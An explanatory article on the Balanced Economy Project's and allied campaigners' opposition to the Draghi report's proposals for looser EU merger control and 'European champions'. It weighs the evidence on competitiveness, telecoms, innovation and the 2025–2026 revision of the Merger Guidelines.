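# Nicholas Shaxson and the Balanced Economy Project on the Draghi report and European "competitiveness"

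## The Draghi report and the campaigners who opposed it

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, set out how the European Union (EU) could grow faster and depend less on other powers. He wanted the European Commission, the EU's executive and main competition authority, to give more weight to innovation and scale when it reviews mergers. This strengthened an old demand for "European champions", European companies that grow large enough to rival foreign giants with the help of mergers, subsidies or lighter rules. The Balanced Economy Project (BEP), an anti-monopoly group co-founded by the writer Nicholas Shaxson, opposes the idea. BEP argues that such firms would gain power over customers, workers and suppliers at home, and that Europe would still depend on foreign technology companies.

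### Nicholas Shaxson and the Balanced Economy Project

Shaxson is a journalist who lives in Berlin and has written for the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Vanity Fair. Harvard Kennedy School's *Nicholas S*, a profile in his own words, lists his books: *Poisoned Wells* (2007), on oil and politics in West Africa; *Treasure Islands* (2011), on tax havens; and *The Finance Curse* (2018), on the harm that an oversized financial sector does to its own country. In the last of these, the closest to the present dispute, Shaxson attacks the idea that a country must stay "competitive" by overlooking money laundering and cutting taxes for big business, according to the publisher's summary, Penguin's *The Finance Curse*. BEP later made a similar complaint about EU policy.

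He founded BEP in 2021 with Michelle Meagher, a British competition lawyer. The Tax Justice Network, the campaign group where he had worked until then, helped to fund it, as Bou Mansour announced in *Nicholas Shaxson to lead new anti-monopoly organisation*. BEP's website also lists John Christensen, an economist and co-founder of the Tax Justice Network, as a founder. BEP accepts money from grantmaking bodies and individuals, but not from corporations or political parties.

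BEP deliberately uses the word "monopoly" loosely. Economists define "market power" as a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or dictate terms without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. BEP uses "monopoly" to mean an excess of this power, even where several sellers remain, and it includes political power in the term. Its example is Amazon, which has many competitors. A merger can therefore alarm BEP even if it leaves several sellers in the market.

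Shaxson no longer works at the Balanced Economy Project (BEP). In a notice on its site, *Update from Nicholas Shaxson*, he wrote that he was "stepping back from work at BEP" to do research and write a book, and would keep contributing to its newsletter, *The Counterbalance*. His Wikipedia entry dates the departure to 2024. Claire Godfrey is now BEP's executive director, and Shaxson does not appear on the team page. He has continued to work on the same subject under his own name. ProMarket's *Nicholas Shaxson* lists an article in which he, Aline Blankertz, Todd Davies and Justine Haekens urge the Commission to use accounting and financial analysis against excessive prices, and in his Harvard project he is trying to estimate Google's excess profits in Europe. BEP's texts on Draghi, by contrast, come from organisations, mostly writing jointly, and the claims in them belong to the signatories.

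### The report and its diagnosis

Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, asked Draghi for the report in 2023, and he published it on 9 September 2024. It is about 400 pages long. Part A covers the general strategy, and Part B contains detailed proposals. The report is not binding, and the Commission's page, *The future of European competitiveness*, describes it as Draghi's "personal vision".

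Draghi's diagnosis starts from growth. At 2015 prices, the gap between EU and US output widened from slightly more than 15% in 2002 to 30% in 2023. Faster American population growth accounts for part of that. Per person, and adjusted for price differences, the gap grew only from 31% to 34%, and Draghi attributes about 70% of it to lower productivity in Europe. Europe is especially weak in technology. Only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies are European, and between 2013 and 2023 the EU's share of global technology revenue fell from 22% to 18% while the American share rose from 30% to 38%. Draghi estimates that the EU must raise annual investment by around 5 percentage points of GDP to catch up, cut emissions and rearm.

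Competition policy is a small part of Draghi's remedy, which gives more space to research funding, energy prices, capital markets, defence and the unfinished single market. Levy, Chutrova and Wierzbicka (2025) write in *How the Draghi report may impact EU merger control* that the competition chapter nevertheless gave "renewed impetus" to the long-running argument over whether the Commission should use merger law to serve industrial policy.

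### How the Commission reviews a merger

Merger control is the review in which an authority clears a merger, clears it with conditions, or blocks it. The Merger Regulation of 2004 governs it at EU level. Companies must notify the Commission before completing a deal if their turnover passes certain thresholds. The main threshold requires combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and EU turnover above €250 million for each of at least two of the firms. National authorities normally handle deals below the thresholds.

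After notification, the Commission has 25 working days for a first-phase review, or 35 if the firms offer concessions. Most cases end there. If serious doubts remain, the Commission opens an in-depth second phase of 90 working days, which it can extend to 125. The firms are not allowed to complete the deal during the review. The Commission can then clear the merger, demand remedies such as the sale of a business to a rival, or prohibit it. The firms can challenge the decision before the EU courts.

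The legal test is whether the merger would "significantly impede effective competition", in particular by creating or strengthening a dominant position. If two of a country's four mobile operators want to merge, the Commission asks how many customers now treat the two as alternatives, whether the remaining operators could hold prices down, and whether a newcomer could enter. It can object even if the merged company would not be the largest in the market. The firms may reply with an efficiency claim, arguing that benefits such as lower costs or more innovation outweigh the loss of competition.

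The Regulation does not spell out how to answer these questions, so the Commission explains how it judges mergers in its published Merger Guidelines. It can rewrite the guidelines without a vote in the Council or the European Parliament, but it cannot use them to change the Regulation's legal test, which the courts ultimately interpret. This explains why so much of the dispute has been about the guidelines. Draghi thought the treaties were already broad enough and asked for "a change in operating practices and updated guidelines".

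### What Draghi proposed on competition

The central proposal, in Part B of *The future of European competitiveness*, is an "innovation defence". Merging firms could argue that their deal would make them more able and willing to innovate, for instance because they need to pool resources to cover large fixed costs and reach "the scale needed to compete at the global level". Draghi's example is Airbus. The firms would have to prove their case, including that the merger would not harm consumers in the long run. They would also commit to investment levels that the Commission could check afterwards, with penalties for falling short.

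Draghi limits the defence, which "cannot be used to justify further concentration by already dominant companies", and he thinks efficiencies are unlikely to justify a merger in sectors without foreign competition. In Part A he warns against "policies of defending 'national champions' that can stifle competition and innovation". He also calls the evidence that competition stimulates productivity, investment and innovation "overwhelming". This is not an unconditional case for champions, but he uses the word approvingly in the chapter on computing and artificial intelligence, where he wants AI developers to cooperate with "EU-wide industrial champions in key sectors", with protection from antitrust enforcement.

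Draghi goes furthest on telecoms. He counts 34 mobile network operators in the EU against three in the United States and four in China, and argues that low prices have reduced the profits that would pay for fibre and 5G. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, since those 34 operate across 27 countries and no customer can choose among them all. He wants the Commission to define telecoms markets at EU level where this helps cross-border integration, to give investment promises more weight, and to seek such promises as remedies rather than "partial de-consolidations or the transfer of physical assets". This is hard to reconcile with the competition chapter, which asks authorities to be especially careful in sheltered sectors. Telecoms looks much like one, since a household in Lisbon cannot buy its mobile service from an operator that has no network in Portugal.

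Other proposals would give the Commission more to do:

- A separate body would assess security and resilience in sectors such as defence, energy and space, and the competition department would weigh its findings in merger decisions.
- In the most worrying cases, merging firms would report data on competition after the deal, and the Commission could intervene on the strength of those reports.
- A "New Competition Tool" would let the Commission study a whole market and design remedies for structural problems together with the firms in it. Draghi would confine it to tacit collusion, markets whose consumers need special protection, markets with fragile supply, and cases in which earlier remedies have failed.
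- A footnote suggests compulsory notification above a certain deal value, as in Austria and Germany. That would catch purchases of young firms with few sales, which turnover thresholds miss.

Campaigners had also wanted something like the New Competition Tool. In May 2024, ARTICLE 19 (2024), a freedom-of-expression group opposed to European champions, asked for powers to investigate entire industries, like those in Britain and Germany. But a year after Draghi's report, the law firm Linklaters found no current proposals for such a tool (*Happy birthday to the Draghi Report*).

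Independent readers disagreed about the chapter. The Brussels think tank Bruegel welcomed it as balanced in *The long-awaited Draghi report is a boost to robust competition enforcement* (2024). In *Draghi's plan to rescue the European economy*, an assessment for the Centre for European Reform, Tordoir, Berg and colleagues (2024) called it "hardly an unconditional endorsement" of champions but still judged competition policy a weak point of the report. They found little evidence behind the proposals. On telecoms, they objected that Draghi does not weigh any gain in investment against higher prices, even though most European businesses buy connectivity rather than sell it. They also doubted the investment promises, because it is unclear what would happen to a firm that broke one. If nobody can undo the merger, the loss of competition is permanent. That seems the hardest problem for Draghi's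 safeguards, whatever his motives.

### What the campaigners did

BEP first intervened four months before the report. Draghi had argued in a speech at La Hulpe, near Brussels, on 16 April 2024 that fragmentation was denying European firms the scale of their American and Chinese rivals. Thirteen organisations replied on 8 May in an open letter to him and von der Leyen, LobbyControl's *Draghi report lacks transparency and risks capture by big business* (2024). The signatories were BEP, Corporate Europe Observatory, Cyber Rights Organisation, Defend Democracy, Foxglove, The Good Lobby, LobbyControl, Open Markets Institute, Rebalance Now, Rinascimento Green, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations (SOMO), tax me now and the Transnational Institute. They wrote that "attempting to improve global competitiveness by restricting local competition is misguided". Much of the letter was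 about procedure. Draghi had met industry groups such as BusinessEurope, but the signatories knew of only one meeting with trade unions. They asked for a bigger say for civil society and a list of all his meetings with interest groups.

On 4 September 2024, five days before Draghi's report came out, BEP published a longer briefing with two German groups, the lobbying watchdog LobbyControl and the anti-monopoly campaign Rebalance Now. *European leaders risk increasing inequalities by turbo-charging failed "competitiveness" models* (2024) extended the criticism from Draghi's methods to the idea of competitiveness itself. In both the letter and the briefing, the campaigners were responding to what was then public, namely Draghi's speeches and a report on the single market that Enrico Letta, another former Italian prime minister, had delivered in April. They could not have assessed Draghi's final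 wording on the bar on dominant firms or the New Competition Tool.

Campaigners could back the complaint about access with figures after 18 September, when a list of contributions to the report became public. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels watchdog, analysed the list. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Between the lines* (2024) attributes 157 of the 236 contributions (about two-thirds) to companies, trade associations and consultancies, and 12 (5%) to NGOs, trade unions, and consumer and patient organisations. Much of the rest came from think tanks, universities and public bodies. Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory said that large parts of the report "read like a corporate wishlist". He and his colleagues added that Draghi had never answered the May letter.

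*Critics slam Mario Draghi's landmark EU competitiveness report as 'one-sided'* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that Draghi was an independent adviser and "it was up to him to choose his working methods and consultation process". Draghi's office did not respond to Soler's request for comment. The list of contributors included the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a federation of environmental groups, but the EEB told Soler that it had asked to meet Draghi's team and had taken no part. Civil society's share of the contributors may therefore have been even smaller than the list indicated.

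The count is good evidence of access but weak evidence of influence, because it weighs a single meeting the same as a long position paper, and because companies want different things. Amazon and Google are both on the list, yet Draghi encourages agreements under which very large online platforms would share the cost of telecoms networks, an idea that operators have pushed for and platforms have opposed. Tracing particular passages to their sources would be a better test, and a quick attempt gives a mixed result. Draghi's chart of telecoms revenue and investment uses figures from ETNO, the operators' trade association, and his chart of their returns comes from a bank's equity research. But he cites a Commission study on the benefits of competition, and companies would be unlikely to ask for his New Competition Tool.

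In 2025 the Commission began to revise its Merger Guidelines, and the Balanced Economy Project (BEP) made a submission calling for a more vigorous assessment of mergers. That September BEP also signed a broader protest, *The EU weakens the rules that safeguard people and the environment* (2025), in which 470 civil society groups, trade unions and public interest organisations accused von der Leyen's Commission of planning drastic cuts to labour, social, digital and environmental protections. They delivered it on 9 September, the day before her State of the Union speech. The number of signatories shows that concern about deregulation was widespread, but the statement is about deregulation in general and is not evidence that they all share BEP's view of mergers.

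BEP made the link to market power in its own comment, saying that a competitiveness agenda "that prioritises special interests" would worsen market concentration, push states to compete by lowering taxes and standards, and encourage rent-seeking (gaining income from control or privilege instead of from producing something of value). It added that such an agenda would leave Europe following policy choices made in other regions. This wording leaves room for a competitiveness policy that BEP could accept. Draghi would say that his report offers one, because it defines the aim as higher productivity and rejects a contest for market share.

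## "Competitiveness" and the case against European champions

The Balanced Economy Project, LobbyControl and Rebalance Now based their September 2024 briefing on three claims. The first is that countries do not compete as companies do, so "competitiveness" is a poor guide to policy. The second is that Europe has not fallen as far behind the United States as its leaders fear. The third is that companies that grow large because the EU has relaxed its competition rules will do harm at home. The third is the best supported, and a reader could accept it while rejecting the other two.

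### Do countries compete?

The groups start from the economist Paul Krugman's essay *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994), which they call the classic text. Krugman argued that countries do not compete as companies do. A soft-drink maker that keeps losing customers to a rival goes bankrupt, but Germany cannot go out of business, and when Americans grow richer they buy more German goods and have better ones to sell in return. In his view, a country's living standards depend mainly on its own productivity, and governments that think otherwise tend to waste money on favoured industries or keep out imports.

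Official definitions fit this view. The three groups point out that the World Economic Forum has defined competitiveness as whatever determines a country's level of productivity. The Commission's 17 indicators of competitiveness include investment rates, the use of digital technology and participation in education, and none of them compares one economy with another. Europe would want all these things even if it had no rivals. Used this way, "competitiveness" adds little to "productivity" except the suggestion of a contest, which the groups think companies exploit when they ask for subsidies, tax breaks or permissive merger control.

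Shaxson had made a similar attack in *The Finance Curse*, where the favoured industry was finance, but the similarity does not show that he was the source of the briefing, which has no named author. On this point the groups cite Krugman and a 2022 letter in which 58 economists warned against giving financial regulators a competitiveness objective. They cite BEP's newsletter, *The Counterbalance*, four times, but on other subjects: Europe's monopolies, the banks that promote mergers, Amazon and supermarkets.

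The criticism is weaker against Draghi than against looser talk of a race, because he too defines competitiveness as productivity. Krugman was also writing about ordinary trade, in which a partner's success is mostly harmless. Relative strength matters more if one country can cut off something another cannot do without, and the groups themselves accept that Europe risks "dangerous dependencies".

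The groups also rely on the word "competitiveness" themselves, though they say in an endnote that they offer no definition of it. They write that higher markups hurt competitiveness "on any reasonable definition", and that Europe would improve it, again on any reasonable definition, by taxing foreign shareholders' excess profits and spending the money on its own priorities. If competitiveness means productivity, moving a euro from an American shareholder to a European treasury makes Europe richer, but no more productive until someone invests the euro well. If it means success in exporting, a high domestic markup might even help, because a company could use the profits from captive customers at home to undercut its rivals abroad. The groups could avoid this problem, without weakening the rest of their case, by naming the outcome they care about, such as prices or wages.

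### How far behind is Europe?

In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that the EU economy, measured in dollars, had shrunk from 91% of the size of the American economy in 2013 to 65%. The three groups call this a scare story, and most of the fall does come from the exchange rate. A euro bought about $1.33 in 2013 and about $1.08 ten years later. Even if the two economies had grown at the same pace in their own currencies, the ratio would have dropped to about 74%, which is roughly two-thirds of the fall. The rest reflects faster growth in American output and prices.

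The groups overstate their case when they attribute Europe's slower productivity growth largely to exchange rates and to Europeans' choice to work shorter hours. They say the difference disappears at purchasing power parity, which converts currencies by what money buys in each place instead of at market exchange rates. But Draghi's main comparison uses constant prices, which removes the currency swings, and the gap in total output still doubles.

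Draghi's purchasing-power figures support the groups' case better. On this measure the gap in output per person barely widened, and Funcas (2025), a Spanish research foundation, describes it as "more stable" than the gap in total output. But a gap of a third is still large, and Draghi attributes most of it to productivity, so shorter working hours can explain only a limited part. He also found that European labour productivity had fallen from 95% of the American level in 1995 to below 80%, a passage quoted in *The Draghi Report*, an assessment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

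In *Draghi's Report* (2024), an article published with the report, Draghi wrote that real disposable income per person had grown almost twice as much in the United States as in the EU since 2000. That figure is an average, so it doesn't show who gained. *Is Europe falling behind the United States?* (2025), from the French economic institute OFCE, attributes most of the benefit of strong American growth to the richest. But it also finds that the euro area has lagged since 2008 in real output per person at purchasing power parity, the measure the groups rely on. The euro area excludes Poland and some other fast-growing EU members, which may be why it looks worse than the EU as a whole.

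The groups offer two more signs of economic health. The EU has run a cumulative trade surplus in goods of €1.3 trillion since 2012, and Denmark, which has generous social protection, came first in a world ranking of competitiveness. Neither is much of a guide to productivity across the EU. A region can run a surplus because its households spend little, and we can't infer much about the other 26 members from one small, rich country.

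So the fall from 91% to 65% is mostly an illusion, but there is a large and long-standing gap. Draghi calculates that without the technology sector, European productivity growth over the past twenty years would have roughly matched America's. That may be a reason to help technology firms grow, but it gives supporters of European champions little reason to let banks or supermarkets merge more easily.

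### What champions might do at home

A markup is the amount by which a price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. A firm with market power can raise its markup, and when its customers are other European businesses, their costs rise too. The three groups expect such a firm to invest less, because its customers have no other supplier. It can protect its position by buying young firms to shut down products that might have become rivals (known as killer acquisitions), or by selling at a loss until a competitor gives up. Workers can also lose, because a dominant employer can hold down wages, and a firm that raises prices sells less and so needs fewer staff.

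Dependence on one supplier also creates a single point of failure. The groups give Boeing as an example. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said the aircraft maker had become effectively too big to fail and that foreign countries could use it as leverage over American policy. The groups also cite the US Department of Defense, which concluded that extreme consolidation among arms makers had raised costs and weakened national security.

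For Europe, their main evidence is the European Commission's *Protecting competition in a changing world* (2024). Over 25 years, on average and across a wide range of sectors, Commission staff found four changes:

- Concentration increased, both in whole industries and in narrower markets.
- Markups and profits rose, especially among the firms where they were already highest.
- Leading firms pulled further ahead of the rest in markups, profits and productivity.
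- Business dynamism declined.

The groups also cite the economist Jan Eeckhout, who estimates a larger rise in average European markups, from around 10% of cost in the 1980s to around 60%.

None of this shows that mergers were the cause. A program may cost €100 million to write and almost nothing to copy, so as software spreads through the economy, markups can rise without any loss of competition. Concentration also rises when customers move to better firms. The economists Shapiro and Yurukoglu reviewed mainly American research and concluded that the evidence does not show a widespread decline in competition and often looks like "competition in action". The growing productivity lead of Europe's top firms fits their reading at least as well as BEP's. Research on acquisitions is more relevant. Martinez Cillero, Napolitano and colleagues (2026), at the Commission's research centre, used a new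 set of company data to study technology acquisitions and market power, and warned that the usual measures of concentration may miss some of the risks that large technology firms pose to competition.

The groups object that fighting foreign giants with European champions is like "unleashing home-grown King Kongs" against Godzillas, since both monsters trample the city. They would prefer to restrain all the giants, foreign and European, for instance by breaking up dominant firms. The Commission nonetheless presented its new merger rules in December 2026 as a way to help companies become global champions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026).

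The comparison works for a champion with captive customers, but works badly when the giants compete for the same customers. Draghi's own example is Airbus, and airlines are better off with Airbus and Boeing than they would be with Boeing alone. A merger between two mobile operators in one country, by contrast, takes away a choice and puts no new pressure on any American firm.

### The telecoms example

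Draghi's contrast between Europe's 34 mobile operators and America's three has become a standard argument for mergers. In most EU countries, however, customers choose among three or four networks, much as Americans do. The three groups also have a more basic objection, which is that telecoms is a utility, like electricity, that other businesses need in order to work. They argue that Europe should therefore judge the sector by prices, investment and quality of service, not by the operators' size or profits. Common standards and fair access, in their view, can make networks in different countries work together without common ownership.

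The groups cite research that found American prices seven times as high as Italian ones. That ratio depends on which country is chosen and what is measured, since comparing prices per gigabyte can give a very different result from comparing monthly bills. *What Draghi gets wrong*, a post on the pro-market economics blog Silicon Continent, puts mobile service at about €15 a month in Europe and €43 in the United States, a smaller gap. Higher American incomes cannot explain a threefold difference, although larger data allowances may explain some of it. But if Americans and Europeans have a similar number of networks to choose from, that number cannot explain the difference either. The price gap is good evidence that European customers get a better deal, but weaker evidence about how a merger would affect them.

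The operators reply, as Draghi does, that low prices reduce investment. They argue that they earn less from each customer than American operators do, and so have less to invest per person. GSMA's *A Dynamic Framework for the Assessment of Horizontal Mergers* (2026), a study that the mobile industry's trade body commissioned, urges authorities to look beyond "headline prices" to innovation and new capabilities. Connect Europe's *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe’s competitiveness ambitions into economic reality*, the European operators' response to the new rules in December 2026, describes competition in telecoms in terms of the ability to build networks, but gives no figures for revenue or investment per person.

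Even with such figures, the operators would need to show that a merged company would spend its extra profit on the network. Higher profits make investment affordable, but a merger weakens an operator's reason to invest, because it is less likely to lose customers if it doesn't. Spending is also an unreliable measure. A merged company may spend more than either of its parents did but less than the two combined, and customers lose nothing if the saving comes from no longer building two masts on the same hill. Comparing coverage, speed and price before and after a merger would be a better test. The groups say that years of research overwhelmingly show higher prices after mergers, with no gain in quality or investment.

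### Does concentration help innovation?

The most serious objection to BEP's case concerns innovation. ITIF argues that innovation is often highest in markets with a few firms and lower in both monopolies and markets with many firms, a pattern shaped like an upside-down U. The economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues proposed an explanation in 2005. When firms are closely matched, more competition makes them try harder to get ahead of each other by innovating. A firm that is far behind may give up, because fierce competition would reduce the profit it could make by catching up.

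Silicon Continent cites the same research to defend strict merger rules. Both sides can cite it because the curve does not show where a particular market sits. A merger could help a market with too many small firms, but it may push a market with three or four large ones past the peak and down the other side. The curve also compares levels of competition rather than tracking what happens after firms merge.

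Joel Stiebale and Florian Szücs tracked merging firms and their rivals in a study that the European Commission published on 4 September 2026. They linked firms in the Commission's case files to patent records and company accounts, matched them with similar firms outside the mergers, and compared how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. If patents fell by 5% in the comparison group and by 23% among the merging firms, for example, the estimated effect of the merger would be a fall of 18 percentage points.

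In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, Barbini and Renié (2026) reported for BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, on a study by Stiebale and Szücs of almost 4,000 mergers that the Commission had cleared since 1990. Over the five years after a merger, patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, fell by around 18%, while markups and profits rose by about 3–5%. Both changes appeared among rivals as well as the merging firms. Stiebale and Szücs concluded that enforcement "has likely not been too strict over the past decades".

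The result among rivals has two possible explanations. When two competitors merge, the others may also feel less pressure to innovate, as BEP would predict. Or there may be fewer new ideas left to find in a technology, so that everyone in the field patents less and some firms merge as a result. Matching firms on their past records reduces this second problem but cannot remove it, since managers may see the decline coming before it shows in the data. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, and some mergers may have helped even if the average effect across thousands was negative. BEUC's headline, that EU merger control has been "too lenient", is somewhat stronger than the study's own wording. Still, anyone who claims that strict rules have held back European innovation now has to explain why patents fell after the mergers that the Commission allowed.

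Other work supports this. Haucap and Stiebale reviewed the literature for the Commission in 2023 and found that in theory mergers could increase or reduce innovation, but most studies of completed mergers between competitors found large negative effects. (Stiebale is an author of both works, so they are not fully independent.) *Assessing EU Merger Control through Compensating Efficiencies* calculates how much 1,014 mergers would have had to cut costs to leave consumers no worse off. For many of them, the necessary savings looked too large to achieve.

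The Commission also paid the consultancy Oxera to study mergers' longer-term effects, and BEP's partner Rebalance Now disputes the study's independence. In *Conflict of Interest*, Bank (2026) objects that Oxera advises companies on mergers, and names Bayer's purchase of Monsanto and Microsoft's purchase of Activision among its cases. The Commission replied that it had taken precautions, including a limit on how much of Oxera's revenue could come from EU merger work. Bank's complaint is a reason to read the study carefully but does not show that any particular finding is wrong.

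Maggiolino (2026) takes a middle position in *Winning the Next Round*. She agrees that bringing laboratories, patents and skilled people together helps innovation but also harms competition, and she thinks authorities should worry only when it weakens the rivalry to innovate. BEP could accept that principle, though it would probably expect to find weakened rivalry more often than she would.

### Growing without merging

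The three groups do not deny that size can be useful, but they object to size achieved "by weakening competition policy". They want start-ups to grow on their own instead of selling themselves to a large technology company, probably an American one. A firm that grows from 10% of a market to 30% has to persuade customers, and its rivals can win them back, whereas a firm that buys a competitor gets its customers as soon as the deal closes, and those customers lose an alternative. The two firms may end up the same size and spread the same fixed costs over the same sales. But merging is much quicker, and Draghi has in mind projects that no single firm could afford while it waited to grow.

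Firms need money to grow, and the groups' own programme would make it harder to raise. They are wary of the capital markets union, the EU's plan to let savings and investment move more freely across borders, because they expect the money to flow to firms that are already powerful. They cite research in which growth suffers once private credit exceeds 90–100% of GDP, a level that Germany (130%) and France (185%) have long passed. But credit is mostly unsuitable for a young technology firm with no profits or collateral, which needs shareholders who can afford to lose their stake. The groups would rely more on public funding and industrial policy, which may help, but they do not show that these could replace the private investors behind America's technology companies.

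Silicon Continent instead blames national regulations that still divide the single market and discourage mergers across borders. The Commission cleared the merger of PSA and Fiat Chrysler, which created the carmaker Stellantis, because it judged that customers would still have enough choice. If firms from different countries seldom merge, merger control is probably not the main reason.

The Silicon Continent blog defends strict merger rules for reasons that owe little to the anti-monopoly movement. It draws on the ordoliberals, German economists and lawyers of the 1930s and 1940s who believed that concentrated economic power had helped the Nazis and wanted competition law to protect a free society. Its main fear is that if the Commission can use its discretion to approve mergers that promise innovation, well-connected firms will have an advantage in persuading it. The post cites American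 research in which mergers between listed companies increased their spending on lobbying by 30%. BEP shares this worry about political power, but it wants to break up dominant firms and tax their excess profits, while Silicon Continent welcomes "superstar" companies and wants simpler regulation. Market-minded economists are therefore useful allies for BEP in opposing looser merger rules, but they are unlikely to support the rest of its programme.

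## How EU merger control should judge size

The Commission consulted the public on new Merger Guidelines between May and September 2025. That gave BEP a chance to turn its case against European champions into rules for judging particular deals. In the Balanced Economy Project's *BEP calls for the EC to revistalise its assessment of mergers*, a summary of its submission, the group asks for "stronger, not weaker, merger enforcement" and makes four demands:

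- The merging firms should have to prove that their deal is harmless. At present the Commission has to prove that it is harmful.
- The Commission should use financial analysis as well as industrial economics, on which BEP thinks it relies too heavily.
- It should distrust speculative claims that future efficiencies will outweigh the harm.
- It should take account of effects on labour markets, media plurality and sustainability.

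BEP also contributed to a longer submission by Digital Merger Watch (DMW), a global network of civil society and research organisations that tries to prevent harmful mergers in digital markets. The submission, *DMW's Contribution to Merger Guidelines Review Public Consultation*, gives the network's common position, so BEP may not hold every view in it.

DMW explains that the network calls for financial analysis because managers decide on a deal by looking at their own accounts. The network wants the Commission to ask for the profits of the units that managers track, instead of figures that a company has arranged for the merger review. The Commission did some of this when the London Stock Exchange bought the data company Refinitiv, using financial analysis to judge whether the merged firm would gain by cutting off its rivals.

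DMW would also compare the price of a start-up with the value of its assets. A buyer that pays €1 billion for a company with assets of €50 million could be paying for a promising product or for the removal of a future rival. The price alone cannot show which, but the comparison is useful for picking out deals that deserve a closer look.

DMW also proposes that the guidelines explicitly include reasoning based on "ecosystems", the sets of linked products that large digital companies build across several markets. A purchase can strengthen such a company even if the target sells something different. The Commission used this reasoning to prohibit the travel site Booking from buying eTraveli, which sells flights. DMW also proposes giving quality, privacy and choice as much weight as price, and requiring merging firms to name consumer representatives for the Commission to consult.

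### How often the Commission blocks a merger

DMW argues that merger control is already weak. From 2004 to July 2025, companies notified 7,354 mergers to the Commission, which opened 176 in-depth investigations (2.4%) and prohibited 15 deals (0.2%). The network writes that the Commission approves "almost 99.9%" of notified mergers. This is slightly too high, because the prohibitions alone lower the rate to 99.8% and firms withdraw other deals during the review. The European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026) similarly reports that over 99% of merger decisions in the past ten years were clearances, about 95% of them unconditional.

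These figures are good evidence that the Commission does not often block mergers, but weaker evidence that it blocks too few. Companies pay lawyers to predict what the Commission will do, and may drop a bad deal before notifying it. Many notified deals are harmless, because the notification thresholds depend on turnover and not on whether the firms compete. For example, an investment fund with no hotels may have to notify the purchase of a hotel chain. The Commission prohibited about 9% of the 176 mergers it investigated in depth.

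DMW also cites research finding that the intervention rate fell from over 9% under the first merger regulation (1989) to below 2% in 2023. That could mean that the Commission became more lenient, or that companies learned which deals to avoid.

But if deterrence worked well, the mergers the Commission cleared should have done little harm on average. Stiebale and Szücs found otherwise, so their study supports BEP's case better than the number of prohibitions does.

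### When market shares are a poor guide

The Commission often uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, to identify mergers that are unlikely to harm competition. The HHI is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. DMW argues that the Commission relies on it too much, especially in digital markets, where a firm with few sales can still be a competitive threat to a large one.

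Take an invented market in which the leader has 45%, two rivals have 30% and 24%, and a start-up has 1%. The leader buys the start-up:

- Before the deal, the HHI is 45² + 30² + 24² + 1² = 3,502.
- After the deal, it is 46² + 30² + 24² = 3,592.

The rise is 90, or twice the product of the merging firms' shares (2 × 45 × 1). Under the 2004 guidelines, the Commission was normally unlikely to object in a market this concentrated if the rise was below 150. Even though the buyer already had almost half the market, the start-up would have needed a share of about 1.7% for the rise to reach 150.

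The 2004 guidelines made exceptions, including for recent or potential entrants with small shares and for important innovators whose shares understate their role, so the Commission could have investigated this deal. DMW's complaint is better understood as a criticism of officials' habits, since those who start with the index may overlook a small company before they consider the exceptions. The network wants officials to look at markups, choice and the diversity of suppliers too.

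The draft guidelines of April 2026 kept a similar threshold. Van Nieuwenborgh's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* describes it as covering mergers that leave the firms with a combined share below 50% and raise the HHI by less than 150. The invented deal, with a 46% share and an HHI increase of 90, would still meet it.

### A small chance of great harm

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in 2023 that the Commission must show that a merger is more likely than not to impede competition significantly. The case, *CK Telecoms*, concerned a merger of two British mobile operators. According to DMW, a strict reading of this test is dangerous in digital markets, where one firm can pull so far ahead that others cannot catch up.

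A second invented deal shows why. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a merger will cause €10 billion of harm and a 70% chance that it will bring a gain of €1 billion. The harm is less likely than the gain, so the merger passes a more-likely-than-not test. But its expected value is

(0.7 × €1 billion) − (0.3 × €10 billion) = −€2.3 billion.

Europe would lose heavily if the Commission cleared many deals like this one, even though most would turn out well. DMW proposes a "balance of harm" approach, in which the Commission would weigh the size of the possible harm as well as its probability. A panel led by the economist Jason Furman recommended something similar to the British government in 2019.

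The arithmetic is right, but the Commission would rarely know the numbers. In this example the deal becomes worthwhile once the chance of harm drops below about 9%, so officials would have to tell a 5% risk from a 15% risk, for a young company in a market that may not exist yet. Officials could justify almost any prohibition by imagining a large enough disaster, and companies could defend almost any merger by imagining large enough benefits. The approach seems safer as a way to choose which mergers to investigate than as a reason to block them.

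There is also a legal obstacle, because the Commission cannot use guidelines to overrule the Court. Barbu-O'Connor (2026) reports in *Draft EU Merger Guidelines* that the Commission wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into its draft.

### Who should have to prove the case

BEP's summary puts the burden of proof on merging firms in general. DMW would shift it only for acquisitions by dominant companies or in concentrated markets. It would treat these as illegal unless the firms could show they were good for competition. Its main reason is that the firms know far more about their business than the Commission can learn in a few months.

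Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp is DMW's best example. The Commission cleared it in 2014 without an in-depth investigation, partly because it thought combining the two services would be technically difficult. Three years later it fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information about matching users' accounts. A company might mislead officials whoever has the burden of proof. But under DMW's rule, unclear evidence would count against a merger, whereas now it counts in the merger's favour.

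If the change applied to every merger, as BEP's wording suggests, it would burden the firms in the great majority of deals, which the Commission now clears without conditions. They would have to prove that their mergers would cause no harm, which is hard to do in advance. Investors might also put less money into start-ups if they expected more trouble selling them. The law firm Freshfields (2026) argued against presumptions of harm in its response to the draft. ITIF's view that innovation often peaks in markets with a few firms is another reason not to treat concentration alone as proof of harm.

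DMW's narrower version avoids most of these drawbacks, since a dominant firm has the resources to make its case and its purchases carry more risk. But this version still conflicts with the courts' interpretation of the law. In its draft *Guidelines on the assessment of mergers under Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2026), the European Commission accepts that it must prove harm and leaves the merging firms to prove efficiencies. A general reversal of the burden of proof would probably require EU governments to amend the Merger Regulation.

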